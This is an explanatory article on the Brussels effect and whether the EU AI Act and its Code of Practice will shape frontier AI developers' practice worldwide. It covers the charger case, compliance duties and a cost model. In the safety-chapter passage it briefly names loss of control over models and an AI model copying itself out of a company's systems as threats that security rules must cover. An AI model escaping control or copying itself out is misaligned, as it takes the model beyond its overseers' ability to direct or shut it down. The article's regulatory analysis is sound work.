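# The Brussels effect and whether EU AI rules become global frontier AI practice

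## What is the Brussels effect?

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union (EU) regulation beyond the EU without an international agreement. It happens when companies follow an EU rule in countries where no law requires it, or when governments elsewhere write a similar rule into their own law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the name in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, and published a book with the same title in 2020.

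Bradford argues that the EU has a kind of power overlooked in the common view of Europe as a fading power, militarily weak and unable to agree on a common position. In Bradford's account, the EU writes rules for its own market, and foreign companies then follow those rules abroad because doing so suits them commercially, without the need for treaties or threats. Bradford also thinks that most of this influence was accidental, because the EU wanted common rules so that goods could move freely among its members.

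The phone charger is an example. In October 2022, EU governments gave final approval to a law on charging sockets. New phones, tablets and other small devices sold in the EU must support USB-C from 28 December 2024, and laptops from 28 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024). Apple, which used its own Lightning socket on the iPhone, had opposed the rule. "We'll have to comply," its marketing chief said in October 2022, according to MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak* (2022). Eleven months later, Apple launched an iPhone with a USB-C socket and sold it in the US too, although no American law required the change.

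### Five conditions

Many governments regulate phones without changing the phones sold in other countries. Bradford's theory is an attempt to identify when a rule will spread abroad. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the original article, sets out five conditions for this to happen.

The market has to be large enough that companies won't leave it to avoid its rules. The EU had about 500 million consumers when Bradford wrote, many of them well off, and Apple was not willing to lose them to avoid changing a socket. The market's size matters relative to a company's sales elsewhere. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on them. Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted because they had many European customers.

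A large market gives a regulator little influence over companies without regulatory capacity, by which Bradford means institutions with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them. Apple could have kept its old charging socket if European authorities had been unable to stop the sale of phones that broke the rules.

The government must also want strict rules, since a company that follows one standard everywhere has to meet the strictest. Shops in Spain can no longer sell new Lightning iPhones, but USB-C iPhones are legal in both Spain and Texas, so a company that wants one phone for both places builds the USB-C model. Governments outside the EU can set the stricter standard too. Bradford notes that the United States did so for corporate governance with its Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, though scholars dispute whether that law raised standards abroad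 or simply drove foreign companies off American stock exchanges.

The fourth condition is that the rule must apply to something that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Companies can leave a stock exchange, and money can go elsewhere when a tax or a disclosure rule becomes a nuisance, but phone buyers in the EU are unlikely to move away to avoid a charger rule. Apple could move its factories and head office to any country and still face that rule, because it applies to phones sold in the EU.

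Even when the first four conditions hold, a company may follow the rule only in the EU. Apple, for example, could have sold USB-C phones in Europe and Lightning phones everywhere else. The fifth condition is therefore that the company's production or conduct must be hard to split between markets. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory". Without it, the theory would explain why a foreign company obeys the EU in the EU, but not why it would do the same at home.

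Divisibility is how easily a company can follow a rule in one market and not in others. Cost is often the obstacle. In Bradford's account, Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with EU chemicals law because one process was cheaper than two. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe from the rest, or legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, though American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some companies could split their products but would rather not tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better treatment. Labour rules, by contrast, are highly divisible. An American company can give its German staff the holidays that European law requires and its staff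 in Ohio far fewer.

Apple's response to the charger law falls on both sides of this line. The law also gives buyers the right to get a device without a charger in the box. MacRumors' *New M5 MacBook Pro Ships in Europe With a Surprising Omission* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Apple began selling a new laptop in Europe only without a charger, which the law did not require, while Americans still got one in the box. Apple said it was anticipating the European rule. British buyers lost their charger too, although Britain had left the EU. A socket is part of the machine's design, so a second version is expensive, whereas the contents of the box can differ between countries at almost no cost. Divisibility therefore has to be judged duty by duty, because one part of an EU law may spread around the world while another stays in Europe.

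A company's need to sell the same product worldwide can change over time. Bradford points out that a company in this position has a reason to look for ways to sell different versions in different markets, and that new technology may make this possible.

### The California effect

The idea that a market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere is older than Bradford's work. In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", because California's strict rules on car exhaust had spread to other parts of the United States. Until then, many writers on globalisation had expected a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business.

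In Vogel's mechanism, companies that sell into the strict market first redesign their products to meet its rules. They then have a reason to ask their own government for the same rules, which would burden local competitors that have not yet paid for a redesign. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, describe how American rules influenced Europe this way in the 1980s. German carmakers were already building cars clean enough for the American market, which strengthened the German government's support for stricter emissions limits across the European Community, the forerunner of the EU.

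In a large sample of developing countries, Perkins and Neumayer found that those exporting cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. This is a correlation, but it is the one the theory predicts. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the cost of controlling all kinds of pollution in each American state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The two results are compatible if the effect works on traded products, such as cars, but is weaker across environmental policy as a whole. The second result is still a reason for caution in generalizing from California's example.

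Bradford adopted Vogel's mechanism. Earlier writers had mostly looked for cases in which a second government tightened its law, but Bradford argues that this often doesn't happen, and that much of the world's business follows EU rules while other countries' laws stay the same.

### Obeying EU law in the EU

Many EU laws apply to foreign companies that serve the EU market. This is their extraterritorial scope, and people often mistake it for the Brussels effect itself. The charger shows the difference in three lines:

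- Apple sells USB-C phones in France because EU law requires it. This is compliance by a foreign company, and no Brussels effect has occurred.
- Apple sells USB-C phones in the United States, where no law requires it, because of the EU rule. This is a de facto Brussels effect.
- A country outside the EU passes a USB-C law modelled on the EU's. This is a de jure Brussels effect.

Bradford is explicit that the Brussels effect begins only when a company that has adapted to EU rules for its European sales decides to use the same standard elsewhere. An American company that obeys EU law only in Europe is not an example, because the law applies there.

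Governments also copy EU rules for reasons other than lobbying by companies that already follow them. Bradford mentions that EU laws are detailed and exist in many languages, so a country with few specialist officials can adapt them instead of drafting its own. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds two more reasons, pressure through trade rules and the EU's influence in international negotiations. Both stretch the term "Brussels effect". A country that adopts a rule because a trade agreement requires it has made a bargain, which can be explained without a theory of market forces.

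Bradford expects companies to move first and legislators to follow, but the charger case only partly fits that order. *Announcement of the Mandatory Phases for Unifying Charging Ports for Mobile Phones*, from Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission, declared USB-C compulsory in August 2023, about five weeks before Apple showed its first USB-C iPhone. The Saudi dates, January 2025 for phones and April 2026 for laptops, nearly match the European ones, but the announcement does not name the EU and refers only to changes in the largest global markets. India's December 2023 plan did aim to align with EU standards, as Krishnan (2023) reported in *India to adopt EU charger rule, Apple's production at risk*. Apple was lobbying for exemptions there, so a company that has accepted a rule in one place may still resist it in the next.

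### Why it matters for frontier AI

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet those duties. By this time European leaders were deliberately seeking the Brussels effect, which had earlier been an unintended result that scholars noticed afterwards. Siegmann and Anderljung recall that in 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel were already calling for an AI counterpart to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which had changed business practice and legislation well outside Europe. When EU governments approved the AI Act in 2024, they said in an official statement that it "can set a global standard".

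Whether EU rules change practice abroad matters more for AI than for phone chargers. Europeans get the benefit of the charger rule once phones sold in Europe have the right socket, whatever phones elsewhere use. But someone could use an AI model that its developer never offered in the EU to attack a hospital network in Rotterdam, or to help make a pathogen that spreads there. EU rules protect Europeans from such harm only if they change what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do outside the EU. Most of these companies are American or Chinese. People outside Europe also have a stake, since they would share in the protection and the burdens of rules they had no vote on.

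Scholars disagreed early on about the AI Act's likely influence outside the EU. Before the law was final, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of it were likely to produce both forms of the effect. They thought the de facto form was especially likely where large American technology companies sell systems that the law classes as "high-risk", such as some medical devices. They thought the law might also affect general-purpose models, because a developer might want every product built on its model to meet EU requirements from the start.

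Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more doubtful, arguing that the dangers of AI are too uncertain, and the AI Act too procedural and open-ended, for the EU to give the world a finished standard. Crum expects regulators to watch one another's attempts and borrow what seems to work, with the EU borrowing as much from others as they borrow from it. Both works are forecasts based on the nature of the technology and the text of the law, and Crum says it was too soon to measure the result. What developers and legislators have done since is stronger evidence.

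### Three tests

A claimed Brussels effect has to pass three tests, and the iPhone is a fair trial run for them.

First, a company's practice or a legal requirement must have changed outside the EU. The iPhone meets this condition because its socket changed in America too. A developer's promise to comply with the AI Act would not meet it by itself, because the promise may cover only the models and services it offers in Europe.

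Second, the change must come after people could foresee the EU rule, which may be long before the rule takes effect. Apple's switch to USB-C meets this test. Apple unveiled its new phone on 12 September 2023, as DW's *Apple unveils iPhone with USB-C charger in line with EU law* (2023) reported, after the law had passed but more than fifteen months before the deadline. If an AI developer adopted a safety practice before anyone in Brussels had proposed anything like it, the EU cannot have prompted the practice.

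The third test is that no other explanation accounts for the change better, and even the iPhone passes it only with qualification. Apple said at the launch that it switched because USB-C had become "a universally accepted standard", according to *What is USB-C, the charging socket that replaced Apple's Lightning cable?*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News. This is partly plausible, since Apple had built USB-C into other products for years and might eventually have brought it to the iPhone anyway. But Apple had resisted the EU rule, and one of its executives had said the company would have to comply. The rule probably determined when the iPhone switched, but perhaps not whether it would.

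The rival explanations are stronger for AI. Two governments facing the same new technology may arrive at similar laws independently, or learn from each other as Crum describes. A developer that uses one set of safety procedures everywhere may do so because of EU law, but it may also have wanted them anyway, to reassure customers or satisfy its own government, or because its staff were worried about what they were building.

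## What does EU law require of frontier AI developers?

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever their offices are (marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke, 2026).

A hypothetical example shows the order in which the duties apply. Suppose a company in San Francisco is planning its most capable model yet and wants to release it worldwide, including in the EU, on 1 September 2027. The starting dates are invented, but the deadlines that follow from them come from the AI Act and the Code of Practice.

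### Which models does the law cover?

A company first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. The definition in Article 3(63), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, covers a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. A model that writes code, translates and answers medical questions would meet this definition, but a program that only plays chess would not.

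Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

The threshold that matters to frontier developers is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model above it belongs in its top tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

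Compute is only a stand-in for capability, so the Commission can depart from the threshold in either direction. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If the San Francisco company realises on 1 March 2027 that its planned training run will pass 10^25, it has until 15 March. It can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. A company can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months, if it has new reasons.

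The drafters of the Code meant its strictest part for 5 to 15 companies at any time, but about 33 models were already over the 10^25 threshold in July 2025, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025). The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because one company can have several models, but it was likely to grow. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, though it can change the threshold without a new law.

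A company that keeps its model to itself and sells Europeans only a chatbot must still meet these obligations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and offers that product in the EU. It is less clear how the rules apply before release, because the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping.

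These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's copy of that law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the full list of changes.

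### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models in both tiers. It requires a company to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office can ask to see the documentation, and companies that build products on the model are entitled to the parts they need. A firm in Lyon that builds hospital software on the San Francisco model may have its own duties under the AI Act, and it can't meet them without knowing what the model can and can't do.

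EU law lets authors and publishers reserve their rights against automated copying of their work, so the copyright policy must include a way to recognise and respect these reservations. Prović notes that a company can follow the Code's copyright chapter fully and still lose a copyright case, since courts decide whether it has infringed anyone's rights. The company must also complete a separate training summary, using a template from the AI Office.

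Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the documentation, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. They still need the copyright policy and the summary.

### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

The San Francisco company's model will be in that tier, so Article 55 also applies. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed the duties: the company must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and misuse, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would.

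The Act states those duties in only a few lines. It does not specify how many tests are enough, who should run them, or how many days a company has to report an incident. European standards bodies would normally settle such details, but that can take years, so the EU used the Code of Practice as a quicker substitute.

### How experts wrote the Code, and what signing gives

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which took eleven months. By Prović's account, more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups commented over four rounds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect for AI, was vice-chair of another.

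The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final version has ten. The lower count doesn't prove that the drafters weakened the code, since they could have merged some commitments. But Prović identifies a definite loss in the whistleblower provisions, which the final text replaces with a reference to an existing EU directive. That directive probably would not protect staff in the United States, where most frontier developers do their work.

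The finished Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55 and is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models.

Signing the Code makes compliance easier to prove. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. The AI Office also promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time after signing to implement everything. A company can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for that chapter. It can also withdraw from the Code at any time. Signatories get a seat on a taskforce that discusses with the AI Office how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July 2026 session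 on the safety and copyright chapters.

However, signing the Code of Practice does not give developers a safe harbour, because the Code's opening states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*).

### From training to release

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the San Francisco company has to do if it signs.

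EU law first requires a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The company's leadership must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The four-week deadline can fall months before the model is ready. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

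The framework has to divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached. For biological weapons, a company might put a model that explains textbook biology in a low tier and one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen in a high one. The company then describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one.

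Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office, writes that this part of the Code mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, but adds more detail. Prović concludes that the Code's purpose is more to give legal weight to norms that were already emerging internationally than to export new rules through a Brussels effect. If that is right, the mere fact that a San Francisco developer has a safety framework is poor evidence of European influence.

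Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The company also has to look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. It then tests the model. The testers have to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse it, and they need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can prevent them from seeing what the model is able to do. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of these tests, so testing for a 1 September release would start by early August.

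Outside evaluators must also test the model, and the company must not have financial or managerial power over them. Under one of two exceptions, the company can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one it knows well. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially add to the risk, so a company's most capable model yet will rarely qualify.

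The other exception, which seems more likely to be used, applies when the company has looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Few organisations can test for bioweapons risk at this level, so how often companies can use this exception depends largely on how hard the AI Office expects them to look.

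The company uses the results to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It may go ahead only if they are, with a margin for error. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back. The Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk, so each company writes its own criteria, justifies them in its framework and applies them itself. Two signatories could judge equally dangerous models differently and both comply with the Code, provided the AI Office accepts their reasoning.

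The security rules are more concrete. The company must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, these must include insiders, and the Code counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider. They must also include a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with good infrastructure but no prior access. A company that expects stronger attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, must plan for those too. These duties end once the company publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download, since there is then nothing left to steal. They also don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

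The company must also assign responsibility for its risks. Someone has to own the risks, someone else has to monitor how they are managed, a board committee or similar body has to oversee both, and auditors have to provide a further check. The European Commission's guide *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies this division of roles as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying.

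The company documents all this work in a model report, which the AI Office should have by release day. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the tests, their results and the safeguards. For each relevant test, the report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model was asked and what it did, so that officials can judge for themselves. It also covers how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

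A company in a hurry can release a model first and send the full report up to 15 business days later, which would be 22 September for the San Francisco model. This is allowed only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and already has an interim version with the reasons for going ahead. The Code therefore doesn't create a licensing system, because the company doesn't need to wait for the AI Office's permission. Officials may not read the full report until Europeans have been using the model for three weeks.

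### After release

The duties last as long as the model is on the market. The company must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with few safeguards, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company generally has to update the report every six months.

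When something goes badly wrong, the company must send the AI Office a first report. The deadline depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

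The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If the company learns on 4 October that its model contributed to a lasting failure of the Portuguese power grid, the first report is due on 6 October. Updates are then due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the problem being resolved.

### What the public gets to see

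Most of this material goes to officials only, and the AI Act obliges them to keep trade secrets confidential.

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Relevant parts, on request | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | The public version | The summary, on the official template |
| Safety framework | Full text, within 5 business days of approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
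| Model report | Full text, by release or up to 15 business days later | A summary, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing required |

The condition in the last column gives companies wide discretion over what they publish. They have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. Even the AI Office may get an incomplete model report, because signatories can redact information when their own country's national security laws require it. US national security law can therefore limit what an American developer shows the AI Office.

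This secrecy also makes a Brussels effect harder to detect. If the Code led a developer to test its models more thoroughly everywhere, the best evidence might be in a report that outsiders never see.

### Who has signed

The official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere and several small European firms. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 on 1 August 2025, so the list has shrunk, but it still includes all the prominent companies that Euronews mentioned.

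xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It must still meet the transparency and copyright duties in Article 53, and show in some other way that it does.

Meta refused to sign the Code, announcing its decision before the first list of signatories came out. In July 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, still gave Meta as the example of a company outside the Code. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and all other Chinese developers are also missing from the list.

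A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, can cause confusion here. Meta did sign this one, along with about 190 other organisations, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Chinese model developers stayed out of this code too, and the only Chinese-owned signatory the article mentions is the computer maker Lenovo. A 2026 headline about Meta signing "the EU's AI code" therefore refers to the labelling code, which does not cover frontier safety.

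Developers that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the law. Article 55, in the consolidated text at EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta therefore has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, as does a Chinese developer that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The Commission warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials know less about how they work.

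The Commission suggests that developers who have not signed the Code of Practice show how they comply with the AI Act through a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code.

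## When does a developer apply one standard worldwide?

A developer that sells a model in the EU has to meet these duties there, but what it does elsewhere is largely a business decision. Siegmann and Anderljung split that decision into whether the company stays in the EU market and, if it does, whether it offers its EU-compliant product everywhere or makes a separate one for Europe. In practice a company answers both questions together, choosing to follow the EU rule worldwide, follow it only in the EU, or leave the EU market. Only worldwide compliance is a de facto Brussels effect.

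### Comparing the three options

A simplified version of Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison needs four amounts:

- V is the company's profit in the EU before it pays for compliance.
- K is the cost of complying with the rule for the EU market.
- S is the extra cost of keeping a separate arrangement for the EU.
- L is the profit the company loses elsewhere if it applies the rule worldwide.

A company that leaves the EU earns nothing there, so leaving is worth 0. Following the rule only in the EU is worth V − K − S, and following it worldwide is worth V − K − L.

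V and K appear in both of the last two sums, so they cancel out when the company compares them. Worldwide compliance beats EU-only compliance whenever L is smaller than S. The company then has to check that staying is worthwhile at all, which it is if V − K is larger than the smaller of S and L. Leaving aside ties, that gives three results:

- The company follows the rule worldwide if L is smaller than both S and V − K.
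- It follows the rule only in the EU if S is smaller than both L and V − K.
- It leaves if S and L are both larger than V − K.

A rich European market therefore keeps companies in Europe, but it doesn't by itself make them apply European rules elsewhere. Whether they do depends on S and L, which is why Bradford gives divisibility so much weight.

Here are three imaginary rules. All the numbers are invented, in millions of euros.

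| Rule | V | K | S | L | Worldwide | EU only | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation duty | 2,000 | 50 | 300 | 100 | **1,850** | 1,650 | 0 |
| One-month release delay | 2,000 | 50 | 20 | 500 | 1,450 | **1,930** | 0 |
| Capability limit | 2,000 | 50 | 400 | 5,000 | −3,050 | **1,550** | 0 |
| Capability limit, small EU profit | 300 | 50 | 400 | 5,000 | −4,750 | −150 | **0** |

Suppose the evaluation duty requires deeper tests for dangerous capabilities. The company could confine the tests and the resulting changes to Europe by maintaining a second model there, at a cost of 300. If it instead sells one model everywhere and fixes what the tests find, it loses only 100 in profit outside Europe. It therefore keeps one model and one standard, and customers in Brazil get a better-tested product because of a European rule.

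A release delay gives a developer reason to treat Europe separately. The developer loses little by blocking European accounts for a month, while making the whole world wait would send customers to rivals. Only Europeans wait, and practice elsewhere doesn't change.

The capability limit is the most demanding of the three. A hypothetical rule might forbid models from finding security flaws in software, which is work that many customers pay for. The Code of Practice sets no fixed limit of this kind. Giving up that business everywhere would cost the company far more than the EU market is worth, so it builds a weaker model for Europe. If its European profit falls to 300, even the weaker model loses money and the company leaves the EU market. The break-even point is a V of 450.

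A company that leaves the EU market can still train the model and sell it in every other country. EU law also no longer gives it a reason to run the evaluations, because leaving to avoid one duty frees it from the others. A very strict rule can therefore have less influence abroad than a milder one.

Even if the company stays, a strict rule can undo the spread of a milder one. Once the company has built a separate European model to meet the capability limit, S for the evaluations drops from 300 to nearly nothing, because the company can run them on that model alone. S is then below L, so the evaluations cover only European customers instead of all customers. Siegmann and Anderljung argue more generally that companies with separate regional products are more likely to apply new rules only in the region that requires them.

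### What the company would have done anyway

L can also be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers outside Europe may treat EU compliance as a sign of quality, in which case applying the rule worldwide brings in money.

That complicates the search for a Brussels effect. Suppose thorough evaluations cost 50 to set up and earn an extra 80 outside Europe by reassuring customers. The company would run them without any EU law. If they earned only 30, it would not. But once EU law has forced it to pay the 50 for the European market, it can extend the evaluations to everyone and collect the 30. Leaving aside any benefit inside Europe, and treating K as a one-off cost, the EU rule changes practice abroad only when L is between −K and S, which is −50 to 300 for the evaluations. If L is below −50, the company would have run them abroad without the rule.

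An outsider usually can't tell whether worldwide evaluations earn 80 or 30, because the evaluations look the same in both cases. The model also assumes that the company obeys the law in Europe. If enforcement is weak, the company has a fourth option, which is to ignore the rule, and it would then have no European practice to extend to other countries.

### How early the versions must diverge

S depends heavily on the stage of development at which a European version has to split from the others. Siegmann and Anderljung call this split a fork. A developer designs a system, gathers data, trains a model on it, adjusts the model with further training (fine-tuning), tests it, and then offers it through an app or another interface. The developer does nearly all of this work twice if the versions split at the data stage, but very little of it twice if they split at the interface.

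A company can sometimes follow a rule only in Europe by changing a product after it is built. To meet revised rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot can be added even later, because a website can show it only to European visitors. But if a rule limits what a model may learn from, a company that wants to follow it only in Europe may need to train a second model.

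In *Policy Debate*, published by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in November 2022, Markus Anderljung said that retraining a model from scratch for one market is expensive, but that many AI systems have a filter controlling which outputs users may see, and changing that filter for one market is cheap. Training a second model also loses a major advantage of general-purpose models, that one expensive training run can serve any number of customers.

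The company must also be able to tell which users are in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to cost little, since a user's app store region or IP address would probably be enough.

Developers usually favour one worldwide standard when a separate EU version would have to diverge early in development, but not if the rule itself requires something local. If the EU required companies to train models only on European data, they would have to build a separate European model whatever they did elsewhere. Anderljung warned in the debate that such a rule could badly undermine the EU's influence abroad.

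Some compliance costs grow with the number of customers, while others are mostly fixed. A company that extends human content moderation to another continent has to hire more moderators, and Siegmann and Anderljung mention a 2021 report that put Facebook's at between 15,000 and 35,000 people. Testing a model costs about the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. So as a developer's sales outside Europe grow, rules that cost a share of revenue become less likely to spread, while rules with a fixed cost become easier to absorb.

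A developer's choice also depends on its competitors, because a month's delay hurts it much more if they release on time than if they all wait. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expect worldwide compliance to be more likely in a market with a few large companies, which can settle on the same approach without any of them falling behind. Their example is an EU code on illegal hate speech, which Google, Facebook and others applied worldwide.

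### Which duties are hard to divide?

The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for each of the duties that frontier developers now face.

| Duty | What it would take to keep it in Europe | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model | A second model | Every market where the company sells the model |
| Protecting the weights | A second model, stored apart | Every copy of the model |
| Respecting copyright reservations in training data | A second training run | Every market where the company sells the model |
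| Safeguards against misuse | A second model, or only a filter for European users | Depends on the method |
| Assigning responsibility for risks | Separate management for European products | Mostly worldwide |
| Documentation for business customers | Withholding existing documents from others | Often worldwide |
| Model reports and incident notices | Almost nothing, since they go to the AI Office | EU only |
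| Release date | A block on European accounts | EU only if waiting is expensive |

Security is the clearest example of a duty that a company can't sensibly limit to one region. If the same model weights are stored in data centres in Ireland and Oregon, protecting only the Irish copy is pointless, because a thief could steal the Oregon copy instead.

Evaluations are nearly as hard to divide by region, because the results describe the model itself, wherever it is used. If a company's European tests show that its model can help someone make a pathogen, the company knows that the same model can do so in Texas. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies might feel compelled to fix such problems everywhere, particularly if an American court could later find that the companies had good reason to know about them. They also raised the possibility that a company might instead separate its products and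 risk teams so that European findings didn't apply elsewhere, though this is difficult when there is only one model.

But two gaps remain. The company can respond to a bad result with a filter that it switches on only for Europeans, so finding a danger doesn't guarantee that users elsewhere are protected from it. It can also launch in the United States while the tests it needs for Europe are still running. Americans would then use the model for weeks before the tests were finished, and would benefit from them only afterwards. With the invented numbers above, launching a month later in Europe costs 20, while applying the evaluation duty worldwide costs 100, so a developer in a hurry could find a staggered launch attractive.

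Neither gap helps much with open-weight models. Once a company publishes the weights, users can remove filters, and the company can no longer monitor how they use their copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how to govern such models, notes that the Code of Practice therefore encourages developers to concentrate on adding safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly and warning businesses that build on it. Safeguards that a developer trains into the weights reach every country where people download the model.

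All of this applies only to models that the company offers in the EU. EU rules give it no reason to test or safeguard a model that it sells only elsewhere, so it may apply one standard to a model worldwide and still treat its other models differently.

The duties on management could reach further, because a company has one board. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that companies would often apply a new risk management system worldwide, since most of the cost is in setting it up. They cite an estimate made for the Commission that a smaller kind of system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year after that. Those sums are trivial for a frontier developer, although extra staff to monitor products in more countries would add to them.

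The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) likewise argues that separate AI governance systems for different markets may prove too complex and inefficient. But it notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services, so inconvenience alone was not enough to stop them from dividing their products.

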